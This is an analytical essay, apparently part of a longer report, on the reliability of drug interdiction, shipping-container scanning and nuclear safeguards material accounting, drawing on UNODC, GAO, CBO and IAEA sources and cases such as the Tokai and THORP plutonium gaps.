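Global potential cocaine manufacture rose by 75 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the unadjusted weight of seizures rose by 125 percent, according to a UNODC passage reproduced on the website Drug War Facts. UNODC concluded that the interception rate had probably increased, but not by enough to reduce the amount of cocaine available. For example, suppose producers made 100 tonnes in 2010 and officials seized 40, leaving 60. If producers made 175 tonnes in 2020 and officials seized 90, the interception rate would have risen from 40 to 51 percent, but 85 tonnes would be left. Officials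 would have had to seize 115 tonnes, or 66 percent, to keep the supply at 60.

Since then seizures have risen further, by 70 percent from 2020 to 2024 according to UNODC's *Trends in global seizures*. From 2005 to 2024, the correlation between cocaine made and cocaine seized was 0.95. One would expect a correlation that strong if officials seized a fairly steady share of a growing trade, so the record seizures that governments often announce as a success don't necessarily mean that officials are stopping a larger share.

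If the extra seizures had made cocaine scarce, it should have become more expensive or more diluted. NTV's *BM raporu* (2026), a Turkish news report on UNODC's latest annual survey, says that purity has risen and prices have fallen. UNODC also found lower wholesale prices in several important transit countries. Average retail purity rose from 43.5 percent in 2010 to 59.4 percent in 2024, so a buyer who paid the same price per gram in both years paid 27 percent less per gram of pure cocaine in 2024.

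Some enforcement pushes have caused shortages. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 American crackdown on suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. The crackdown targeted a few suppliers of an ingredient that was hard to replace quickly, and cocaine traffickers have few such bottlenecks.

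The effects of the newest enforcement efforts are harder to judge. Colombia's seizures rose 59 percent in 2025, to 445.9 tonnes, according to InSight Crime. In September 2025 the American military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs, a much harsher penalty for crews than arrest. UNODC's latest figures stop at 2024, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether either change affected prices. In early 2026, Colombia One's *New UN Report Warns about Coca Cultivation in Colombia* reported that demand was still rising in the United States and Europe.

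### Moving the route

Cocaine seizures at European ports suggest that traffickers can respond quickly to pressure, though it is difficult to prove that they have. Seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), a summary from the UN's regional information center (UNRIC). Much of that cocaine came in large loads through the big North Sea ports. UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus* reports that in 2024 seizures fell sharply at Antwerp and Rotterdam and rose at many smaller ports. Spain, France and Britain all seized more than in 2023.

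Traffickers may have switched to other ports to avoid those that had tightened their controls. South American officials seized more containers bound for major European destinations that year, so some of the missing loads may never have left South America. Antwerp's customs officers could also have become worse at finding cocaine, which would produce the same seizure figures.

Traffickers change methods as well as ports. Ecuador grows almost no coca, but its Pacific ports and banana exports make it one of the main routes for cocaine leaving the Andes. Palacios describes gangs that replace part of a legitimate load of bananas with cocaine while it is being trucked to the port, leaving the shipping documents unchanged. Others load cocaine into a container without the exporter's knowledge and have accomplices remove it at the destination. Some build hiding places into the walls of refrigerated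 containers, or send divers to attach packages to a ship's hull, where container scanners won't find them. Two-thirds of the seizures linked to shipments from Ecuador took place at the destination port.

When the drug trade shifts to another country, violence can also rise there. Ecuador seized more than 290 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, 30 percent more than the year before, and Colombia One reports that Ecuador's rate of violent deaths had quintupled in five years. The UN report links the violence to the growth of criminal groups there.

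### Drugs that need no fields

Traffickers can avoid much of the interdiction system by switching to a stronger drug. Fentanyl is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin by weight, so a one-kilogram packet can replace 50 kilograms of heroin. If four tonnes of pure fentanyl would supply the United States for a year, smugglers would need to deliver about eleven such packets a day. Cocaine traffickers have to move thousands of tonnes.

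Synthetic drugs also need no farmland. Eligh (2026) argues in *The new drug world* that they have changed the global drug economy far more than the cocaine boom has, because supply chains no longer depend on crops. The first method of estimating the interdiction rate therefore fails for synthetic drugs too, since there are no fields for satellites to photograph.

Afghanistan's ban on opium poppies, announced in 2022, cut supply far more than any customs service could have. Afghan production collapsed in 2023 and has not recovered. Worldwide seizures of opiates, which come from poppies, fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024 as old stocks ran down. But detections of newer synthetic opioids rose in 2024 by more than 80 percent in Europe and by 150 percent in Oceania, according to NTV. UNODC thinks these drugs may be replacing at least some of the lost heroin. *Documenting failure, avoiding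 solutions* (2026), by IDPC, a network of groups critical of current drug policy, adds that poppy growing seems to have moved to neighboring countries and that the synthetic replacements carry a much higher risk of overdose. This evidence suggests that a successful defense against one drug can leave users worse off.

### What interdiction can do

Supporters of interdiction can fairly reply that cocaine would be far cheaper without it. In the example above, a kilogram that costs $2,000 at the port sells for fifty times as much on the street. Coffee grows in the same countries and travels on the same ships, but its price rises far less on the way. Higher prices discourage some people from starting to use cocaine and limit how much others can buy. ThePrint reported a related argument from UNODC, based on data for 2021, that seizures had grown faster than production and had to some extent contained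 the supply.

Reuter and Kleiman's account supports the first part of this reply. Cocaine is expensive because the trade is illegal and everyone in it wants to be paid for the danger. But most of the price increase comes after the drug has landed, from the risks that domestic dealers face from the police and from each other. Banning cocaine and policing the ban can therefore raise its price a great deal even if seizing another hundred tonnes raises it hardly at all. Falling prices suggest that interdiction has not kept up with growing production since UNODC took the more hopeful view, but they don't prove that seizures have no effect, since prices might have fallen further with fewer seizures.

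Customs services can't stop every load and don't plan to. Their seizures add to traffickers' costs, provide evidence for arrests, push smugglers toward smaller and slower shipments, and occasionally cause a shortage lasting some months. These results are worthwhile against a business that has to deliver thousands of tonnes a year at a profit, but they would be worth much less against someone who needed only one delivery and didn't care about the cost. If officials stopped 40 percent of loads, a smuggler who sent five separate loads would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one through.

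## How many shipping containers are inspected, and why are they not all scanned?

Customs officers look for smuggled goods inside very few of the shipping containers that enter American ports. About 12 million arrive each year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016). Detectors check all of them for radiation, but officers took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only about 2 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). In 2007 Congress ordered imaging of every container before it leaves for the United States. The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly postponed this, partly because of the cost and partly because it thinks officers do better by choosing which containers to examine.

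### How officers choose a container

Analysts and software at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) combine shipping data with intelligence to pick out high-risk shipments. Importers and shipping lines must send CBP details of the cargo at least 24 hours before a ship loads at the foreign port, according to a 2025 GAO report on maritime cargo. Shipping lines later send a plan of where each container sits on the ship, which helps officials spot undeclared containers.

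American officers also work with customs services at 61 foreign ports. They can ask their hosts to scan or open a suspicious container before it is loaded. If the hosts refuse, the officers can forbid the loading or mark the container for examination on arrival.

At American ports, CBP's policy is to scan every container for radiation, but that scan can't detect cocaine. Officers take images only of containers that CBP's targeting has flagged. If an image looks suspicious or doesn't match the declared cargo, they may send the container to an examination station, where staff unload it.

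| Check | Share of sea containers |
|---|---|
| Review of cargo data | All |
| Radiation scan | All, under CBP policy |
| X-ray or gamma-ray image | About 5% in 2016, about 2% in fiscal year 2024 |
| Physical opening | Probably less than the share imaged |

Imaging 2 percent of 12 million containers a year comes to 240,000 containers, or about 660 a day across all American seaports. The Congressional Research Service doesn't say how many containers are opened, but the Congressional Budget Office describes opening as a step that follows a suspicious image.

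Officials and critics have long disagreed about these shares because they count different things. Marine Link's *The 5% Myth* (2004) reproduces a release in which CBP objected to the claim that 95 percent of containers went uninspected, because officials reviewed information on all of them. In American law, "screening" a container means assessing its risk and "scanning" it means putting it through a machine, so an official can truthfully say that CBP screens every container even though nobody has seen inside 98 percent of them.

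### Two chances multiplied

As with the steps at an airport checkpoint, the chances here multiply:

chance of detection = chance of inspection × chance that inspection finds the item

If officers imaged 2 percent of containers at random and noticed the cocaine in 80 percent of the images of containers carrying it, they would detect 1.6 percent of the smuggled loads (0.02 × 0.8). Perfect image reading would raise this only to 2 percent, while imaging ten times as many containers would raise it to 16 percent.

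If officers imaged every container, they would still miss one hidden load in five, which is 4,000 times the miss rate that the 99.995 percent standard allows. To meet the standard with a single check, officers would have to inspect at least 99.995 percent of containers and find at least 99.995 percent of the loads hidden in them.

The 80 percent is invented, because there is no good public figure for the real rate. The Congressional Research Service notes that CBP's data don't separate seizures due to scanners from those due to dogs or informants. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) gives some reasons to expect scanners to miss contraband. X-rays that pass through cargo show steel clearly but may show drugs and explosives only faintly. Backscatter X-rays, which bounce off the cargo, show drugs better but can't get through thick or dense objects. Some smugglers have also reportedly begun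 wrapping drugs in carbon paper and foil to hide them from basic X-ray machines.

### The order to scan everything abroad

Congress passed a port security law in October 2006 that required officials to screen every arriving container and to scan or search the high-risk ones. It also set up a pilot program for scanning all containers at foreign ports. The program would expand only after the Secretary of Homeland Security found that the equipment worked well enough, with few false alarms and little effect on trade.

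In August 2007 Congress made scanning the default. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* requires every U.S.-bound container loaded onto a ship abroad on or after July 1, 2012, to first pass through both an imaging machine and a radiation detector. Most of the earlier conditions for starting the scans became grounds for delaying them. The secretary can postpone the requirement for two years at a time by certifying that at least two of six problems exist, such as a high false alarm rate, ports with no room for the equipment, or serious harm to trade.

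The pilot showed that full scanning was feasible at the small port of Qasim in Pakistan, according to the Heritage Foundation's 2008 comment *Scanning for Common Sense*. The conservative think tank, which wanted Congress to reconsider the mandate, raised serious doubts about costs and delays at larger ports such as Hong Kong. In Pakistan, containers pass through X-ray machines and radiation detectors, and American analysts review the results remotely, according to FreightWaves' *CSI's evolution*.

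emptywheel's *DHS Doesn't Want to Scan Shipping Containers* (2009), a blog post about a GAO report on the program, lists other obstacles. Some host governments did not want to do the scans, the technology was not reliable enough, and truck drivers had to take the containers through the scanners. The US government had already paid more than $100 million. GAO also found that CBP had not done a cost-benefit analysis, and that the department was planning a blanket extension almost three years before the deadline.

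The extension came in May 2012. Secretary Janet Napolitano told Congress that scanning every container would slow trade and that foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014. In a leaked letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. A third extension in 2016 moved the deadline to 2018. The requirement is still in the Code, and each extension lasts two years, so the department would have had to renew it in 2018 and every two years after that to stay within the law.

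### What full scanning would cost

Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014* reported estimates of the cost of scanning every container that ranged from $200 million to at least $16 billion. A later CBO study put the cost at $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years, depending on how many foreign ports took part and how efficient the procedures were. The study also estimated the cost of some cheaper alternatives at American ports. These would add to the cost of CBP's existing imaging, which would be about $1.3 billion over the same period.

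| Where officials would image containers | Share imaged | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US ports, at twice the 2016 rate | About 10% | $1–2 billion |
| The 32 busiest US ports | 99.7% | $4–7 billion |
| All 74 US container ports | 100% | $4–8 billion |
| The 121 busiest foreign ports | 100%, after rerouting 3% | $12–22 billion |
| All 453 foreign ports that load for the US | 100% | $22–32 billion |

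Imaging every container at U.S. ports would cost roughly a fifth to a quarter as much as imaging every one at foreign ports. It would also avoid the need to persuade 130 governments to cooperate, some of which might demand that the United States scan its own exports in return. CBO estimates that meeting such demands would roughly double the cost of scanning abroad. But a terrorist could detonate a nuclear weapon in a U.S. port before anyone scanned the container.

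The most expensive scanning option would cost $3.2 billion a year. Assuming a nuclear explosion in a port would cost $1 trillion, the scanning would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an explosion by about 0.3 percentage points. CBO declined to estimate how much scanning would reduce the risk. A smuggler could use trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft instead, and none of the options covers those routes.

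### Cars and trucks

In 2021 Congress required CBP to plan to scan, by 2027, every car, truck and rail container that enters by land. CBP had used its large scanners mostly on vehicles that an officer already found suspicious. It began installing drive-through scanners ahead of the inspection booths, so that vehicles are scanned before an officer speaks to the driver.

CBP estimated that it needed 434 large scanners and had contracted for 153, of which 52 were fully operational in February 2025, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Benedict, 2026, *Border Security*). CBP expected to finish the 153 in December 2029. By 2023, installing a truck scanner cost an average of $4.1 million, compared with the $1.3 million it had expected.

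GAO reports that scanning at the southwest border increased between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, from 2 to 8 percent of cars and from 16 to 27 percent of trucks. The Congressional Research Service gives much lower figures for 2024, at 1 percent of cars and 15 percent of trucks. If the lower figures cover the whole country, that could explain the difference for trucks, but not for cars. The southwest border handles about 76 million of the 98 million cars that enter by land each year, so scanning 8 percent of cars there would mean scanning at least 6 percent nationally. Officials may be counting different things in the two sets of figures.

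CBP's goal was to scan 40 percent of cars and 70 percent of trucks at the southwest border by the end of September 2026, according to *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026). MeriTalk reported that in June Senator Maggie Hassan was still asking the agency whether problems with equipment, staff and planning would keep it from meeting the 2021 mandate.

Even if 40 percent of cars are scanned, a smuggler's chance of being scanned can be lower, because smugglers can choose where to cross. CBP's plan leaves out nine southwest crossings that together handle nearly 40 percent of the border's cars. One is San Ysidro in California, the busiest of all, which lacks room for the machines in front of its booths. A smuggler could avoid the new scanners by crossing there, as 15 million cars do each year. Even at crossings with scanners, drivers can choose an opt-out lane, and local officials decide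 how to inspect those who do.

The scanners don't always run. In fiscal year 2024, only about half of CBP's large scanners met the agency's target of being available 95 percent of the time. The department's Inspector General found that 166 of 361 systems had been out of order at some point, one for as long as 344 days, according to the Latin Times. Some truck scanners stood idle during a GAO visit because the port had too few officers to read the images.

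When the scanners do run, most of the alarms are false. In fiscal year 2024, officers sent about 43,000 vehicles for further inspection based on images from scanners in front of the booths. From May 2024 to May 2025, those scanners contributed to 82 seizures. The two periods only partly overlap, but officers appear to have searched roughly 500 vehicles for each seizure. Some of the other vehicles may have held drugs that officers missed.

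### The target nobody can miss

In 2015, CBP also set a target of inspecting 100 percent of high-risk trucks and containers. GAO found that the agency had never clearly defined "high-risk". Officials told GAO they had not reported any results because they were unsure how CBP had meant to measure the target.

If "high-risk" means the containers that officers chose to inspect, the inspection rate is always 100 percent and the target is meaningless. CBP agreed to define the term, but even a clear definition would not show how many smuggled loads fall outside it.

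### Targeting against random checks

Targeting can find far more contraband than picking containers at random. Suppose 10 million containers arrive in a year, 1,000 of them with contraband, and officers can image 200,000. As before, they notice the contraband in 80 percent of the images that contain it. If they choose at random, they find about 16 loads. If they instead image the 200,000 containers they rate riskiest, and those include 600 of the smuggled loads, they find 480. Industry groups that opposed the scanning mandate in 2014 made this case, and called the targeted approach "highly effective" in a letter that SecurityInfoWatch reported.

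But smugglers can learn what an ordinary container looks like. A gang could set up ten import companies, ship harmless goods through each of them for a year, and keep only the companies whose containers officers never stopped. If all 1,000 smuggled loads looked ordinary in this way, officers would find none of them through targeted imaging.

Random checks give a smuggler nothing to imitate. If officers reserved a quarter of their images, 50,000, for randomly chosen containers, they would still find about four of the disguised loads. That tiny share would hardly worry someone who needed only one delivery, but a gang that reused a company for 100 shipments would face about a one-in-three chance of officers finding at least one load.

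Officers could also tell from the random images that the targeting had failed. They could estimate from the four finds that there were roughly 1,000 smuggled loads in all, as with random searches of cars. Without the random checks, they would find nothing and might conclude that smuggling had stopped. APHIS, the US agency that guards against plant and animal diseases, already samples cargo routinely. Its *AQIM Program Summary* for fiscal year 2025 sets sample sizes for different kinds of sea cargo, with a separate category for Italian tiles.

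CBP's trusted trader program has the same trade-off. More than 10,000 companies have joined, and they bring in about half of American imports by CBP's count. They agree to meet security standards, CBP rechecks their compliance every four years, and in return they face fewer examinations. This frees officers to inspect other cargo, but it also makes members' containers attractive to smugglers. The Ecuadorian gangs that hide cocaine in banana shipments don't need to join such a program, because the exporter's good record and genuine paperwork make an inspection less likely.

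Scanning every container would make a good record much less useful to smugglers, who would instead have to make contraband look like ordinary cargo in the image. It would also make the officers' job of reading the images harder. If 1,000 of 10 million containers held contraband, it would appear in one image in 10,000, and people reading X-rays are more likely to miss something when it is rare. CBP is developing software to flag suspicious images for officers to review, but had not put it into use by September 2025.

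## How reliably would nuclear safeguards detect missing material?

Radiation detectors at American ports are a late chance to catch nuclear material that has gone missing elsewhere. Plant operators and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, are supposed to notice the loss first. When the material comes in separate pieces, such as reactor fuel, inspectors can count it and could come close to perfect detection by measuring nearly all of it. At a large plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, material accounting alone would probably miss the loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs.

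### What inspectors look for

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The adversary is the declaring government, which might divert material into a secret weapons program. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked only selected facilities in 2024, and in India, Israel and Pakistan it checked only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Safeguards don't cover finished weapons, which governments guard themselves.

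The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary expresses losses in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing waste. The 2001 edition also gives a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a loss of that size.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
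| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A government with everything else ready could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in less time than the detection goal allows. It would still have to move the material and assemble the weapon, steps that the conversion times don't include. The agency may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

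### Counting cans

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They choose a detection probability and work out how many items to check. The 2022 glossary lists three common levels: 20 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent. If a store holds N similar items, and a thief would have to empty at least D of them to get one significant quantity, the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept.

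Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so that a missing 8 kilograms means at least four empty cans. Inspectors must check 44 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can, 16 for a 50 percent chance, and six for a 20 percent chance. The 99.995 percent standard would take 92 cans, only about twice as many as the 90 percent level. Such high reliability is practical here because the inspectors need to find just one empty can and the cans stay where they are.

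These figures assume that the instruments always detect when plutonium is missing from a can. The IAEA warns that the real chance of detection can be lower than planned, because a measurement may miss a bad item, especially if only a little is gone. The agency also partly chooses its planned miss rates of 10, 50 and 80 percent, much as banks tolerate some fraud, because it has to divide a limited number of inspections among many sites. Return visits improve detection, and four independent inspections, each with a 50 percent chance of success, have a 94 percent chance of finding cans that are still empty.

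### Why the books never balance

Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder have nothing to count. They keep a running account, stop from time to time to measure what is actually there, and compare the two:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000 and ships 7,950, its books show 550 kilograms. If staff then measure 530, 20 kilograms are unaccounted for. The figure is negative when staff measure more than the books show.

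For items that staff can count, the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found should be zero, and any other number means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. For liquids and powders, the IAEA expects a difference even when nobody has taken anything, because every scale and chemical analysis has some error. Plutonium also sticks to pipes, filters and the walls of equipment, some leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and a little turns into americium by radioactive decay.

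The agency publishes the error it expects in a material balance at each kind of plant. The expected error is 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and 25 percent at a separate waste store.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

At a large plant, an uncertainty of one percent is a lot of plutonium. If 8 tonnes pass through in a year, the standard deviation of the material balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

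Officials must then decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should set the line 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kilograms. To have a 95 percent chance of crossing that line, a real loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above it. The smallest loss that the accounts would reliably detect is therefore

3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

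or about 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses usually go unnoticed.

| Plutonium missing over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

If one significant quantity of plutonium is missing, the alarm is only slightly more likely to sound than if nothing is missing. It misses such a loss 94 percent of the time, about the same miss rate as at the airport checkpoints in 2015. With the same alarm threshold, the system would meet the 99.995 percent standard only for losses above about 440 kilograms.

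Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the formula in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), which revisits a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller of MIT. Miller had calculated a detection threshold of 246 kilograms for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, assuming slightly less plutonium. The IAEA once had a separate, looser goal based on what measurement could achieve, but it had dropped the term by 1991. Lyman suspects that dropping it helped to hide how poor the detection capability was.

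The calculation depends heavily on the 1 percent error. The IAEA says its expected errors date from the 1970s and describes them as achievable in normal operation, so a modern plant might do better. At 0.5 percent, the threshold would fall to about 130 kilograms. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the plant would need an error of 0.03 percent. The threshold also depends on the false alarm rate. The 2001 glossary allowed up to 5 percent, while the 2022 edition gives 1 percent as an example, which would raise the threshold to about 320 kilograms if the error stayed at 1 percent.

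### More frequent accounts, cameras and seals

A plant can shrink the error by balancing its plutonium accounts more often, since less plutonium passes through between balances. With weekly balances, about 154 kilograms would pass through each week, and with the same 1 percent error the threshold would fall to 5 kilograms. Miller concluded that weekly checks could detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plant. Lyman objects that emptying the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would have no time to operate.

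Plants therefore use "near-real-time accountancy", in which they estimate how much material is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. The 5-kilogram figure does not include the errors in those estimates. Running 52 tests a year, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would also produce two or three false alarms.

Frequent accounts help less against a slow loss. If 8 kilograms went missing evenly over a year, about 150 grams would disappear each week, a tenth of the weekly error. Analysts can add the weeks together, but how much this helps depends on the type of error. If the weekly errors were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the threshold for the year would be about 37 kilograms. If they all came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would add up, and the threshold would be 263 kilograms again. The IAEA notes that repeating a measurement does not reduce a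 constant error.

Inspectors also put cameras and seals on equipment and stores, and make some visits at short notice or on random dates. These measures don't depend on weighing plutonium accurately, so they are likely to catch some of what the accounts miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend layers of defense that differ in this way. If cameras and seals hypothetically detected 90 percent of diversions, independently of the accounts, the combined miss rate for 8 kilograms would fall from 94 to about 9 percent. The 2001 glossary says detection probability can be quantified for safeguards based on accounts, but neither edition gives a figure for cameras.

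The two layers may also share a weakness, because the plant belongs to the party under inspection. At Rokkasho, the agency shares an on-site laboratory with the operator, which Lyman thinks raises the risk of tampering. The team that designed the safeguards there called full cooperation by Japan and the operator the most important factor in their success, but an adaptive adversary would not cooperate.

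### Gaps that took years to explain

Japan's Tokai plant began extracting plutonium from used fuel in 1977. In January 2003 the government acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the reactors were estimated to have sent it. OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium* reports that the plant had recovered 6,890 kilograms, which makes the gap about 3 percent, and that experts would normally expect 1 percent or less. The gap averages about one significant quantity a year over 25 years.

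A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. It said 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 had gone into the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 had decayed into americium. The remainder was about 0.8 percent of the total, within the normal margin. Lyman questioned how the government could know the amounts in waste so precisely when such waste is very hard to measure. The remaining 59 kilograms is still about seven significant quantities, though nobody has shown that any plutonium left the site.

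A nearby plant that made plutonium fuel also had a gap, which reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed the powder was stuck inside its equipment and built an instrument to measure it there. The instrument's error was about 15 percent, or roughly 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to open the equipment and remove the powder, but the operator refused until an American advocacy group made the dispute public in 1994. After spending $100 million, the operator announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kilograms.

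Outsiders have had trouble following such accounts. The Japanese group CNIC complained in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that official figures for 2004 showed a 13-kilogram decrease without distinguishing plutonium sent to waste from unaccounted-for plutonium.

Britain's Sellafield site reported 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for in February 2005, and the Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium* mentions a gap of 19 kilograms in 2003. The operator blamed complex measurement and said the gap was only a figure in the books. edie, an environmental news service, put Sellafield's gap at around 0.5 percent of the plutonium processed. A gap of that size would be quite normal whether nothing was missing or three bombs' worth had gone.

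### The leak at THORP

Two months after that audit, the operator found a large leak at THORP, Sellafield's newest plant for extracting plutonium. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* (Livens and Bodel) reports that a broken pipe feeding a tank spilled 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid held about 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities (Lyman gives 190 kilograms). None of it left the cell, and the operator recovered it.

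The leak had begun by August 2004, and the pipe broke badly around January 15, 2005, according to the US Department of Energy. According to the plant's safety documents, a leak should have been detected within days. But the gauge meant to show the rising liquid had a stuck float, and for 85 percent of the time since 2000 it had been signaling a different, minor alarm that staff had learned to ignore. A sample taken from the cell in August 2004 contained uranium, but nobody acted on it.

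In March 2005, safeguards staff noticed from the nuclear accounts that the plant was measuring less material than it should have received, which led the operator to find the leak on April 20. Nuclear Engineering International reports that more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown.

The accounts revealed the loss when the safety instruments had not, but they took about eight months, against a goal of three months for plutonium that is still mixed with fission products. Lyman adds that the operator had claimed in 2001 that THORP's near-real-time accountancy was fully operational, and that inspectors from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, also had access to the plant's data and seem to have missed the loss.

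The slow response to the THORP leak is more worrying because nobody was trying to hide the loss. But the leak tested only the plant's material accounting, and a thief would also have had to carry the plutonium out past guards, walls and radiation monitors.

### Programs that were never in the books

Accounts cover only what a government has declared. The best-known secret programs were discovered in other ways. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with unusual powers uncovered a large Iraqi weapons program, part of it at a site where the IAEA had been making routine inspections. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya gave up its program in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

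The main exception is North Korea, where the agency's analysis of samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. This one success in five famous cases can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because the cases exclude any program that was never discovered.

The IAEA began strengthening its methods in 1993. Countries that sign up to the additional protocol, a 1997 model agreement, must supply more information and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyze particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which can show whether a plant has made undeclared material without weighing anything. But Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site, and according to the 2022 glossary, absolute assurance is still not possible.

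Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already measured. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA spent months unable to verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities.

### What the theft records count

Each country is responsible for protecting its own material from theft, and the IAEA has no formal authority over this. The IAEA keeps a database of material that has gone out of control, to which 145 countries report. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025.

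| Likely connection to trafficking or malicious use | Share of the 4,626 incidents |
|---|---|
| Connected | 8% (359 incidents) |
| Not connected | 68% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Most of these incidents are unrelated to bombs. The database includes lost medical and industrial sources and contaminated scrap as well as nuclear material. If every unknown case were trafficking, the trafficking total would be about 1,470 instead of 359. Recent years have had fewer likely trafficking cases. The IAEA (2025) counted three among 147 incidents in 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993* gives six among 168 in 2023.

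Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. More than half occurred during authorized transport, as did nearly 70 percent of those in the past decade. In over 59 percent of the transport cases, the owners never recovered the material, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is roughly 240 thefts. Many thieves may have wanted the vehicle or the scrap metal, so a missing source may not be held by anyone who wants to use it.

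The database covers only losses that somebody noticed and a government chose to report, so none of these numbers is a miss rate. Seizures are also ambiguous, because in each one the police succeeded in recovering material that a site had lost.

Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, has found that in nearly all of the few known seizures of stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium, nobody had noticed the loss beforehand. Most of the amounts were far below a significant quantity, and the accounts are weakest at detecting small losses. In 1992, for example, Russian police arrested Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, with about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They found it by chance, after detaining acquaintances of his over an unrelated theft. Smirnov had been taking small amounts for months, and nobody at the plant had noticed.

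### Fences and licenses

Sites with bomb material rely on guards and physical barriers as well as accounts. In July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, one of the most heavily protected of these sites in the United States. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on it before a guard confronted them. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some security cameras had been out of order for months and that guards had become used to false alarms, much as THORP's staff had. The protesters did not enter the building, and armed guards, thick walls and locked vaults still stood between them and the uranium. One intrusion isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but it showed that three amateurs could get through the outer layers of a site designed to stop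 trained attackers.

GAO has tested a different defense, the licenses that control radioactive material for industry and medicine. Such material can't produce a nuclear explosion, but somebody could use it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity with ordinary explosives. In 2007, investigators posing as a company obtained a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They withdrew a second application, in Maryland, after state officials said they would visit the premises. In 2016, GAO tried again with three fictitious companies and obtained one license.

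Officials granted licenses in two of the five attempts. With so few tests, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Checking in person whether a company existed tended to expose the fictitious ones. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had used fraudulent licenses to buy radioactive material from two American vendors, and this time the vendors had shipped it.

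## Which defenses have come close to perfect, and under what conditions?

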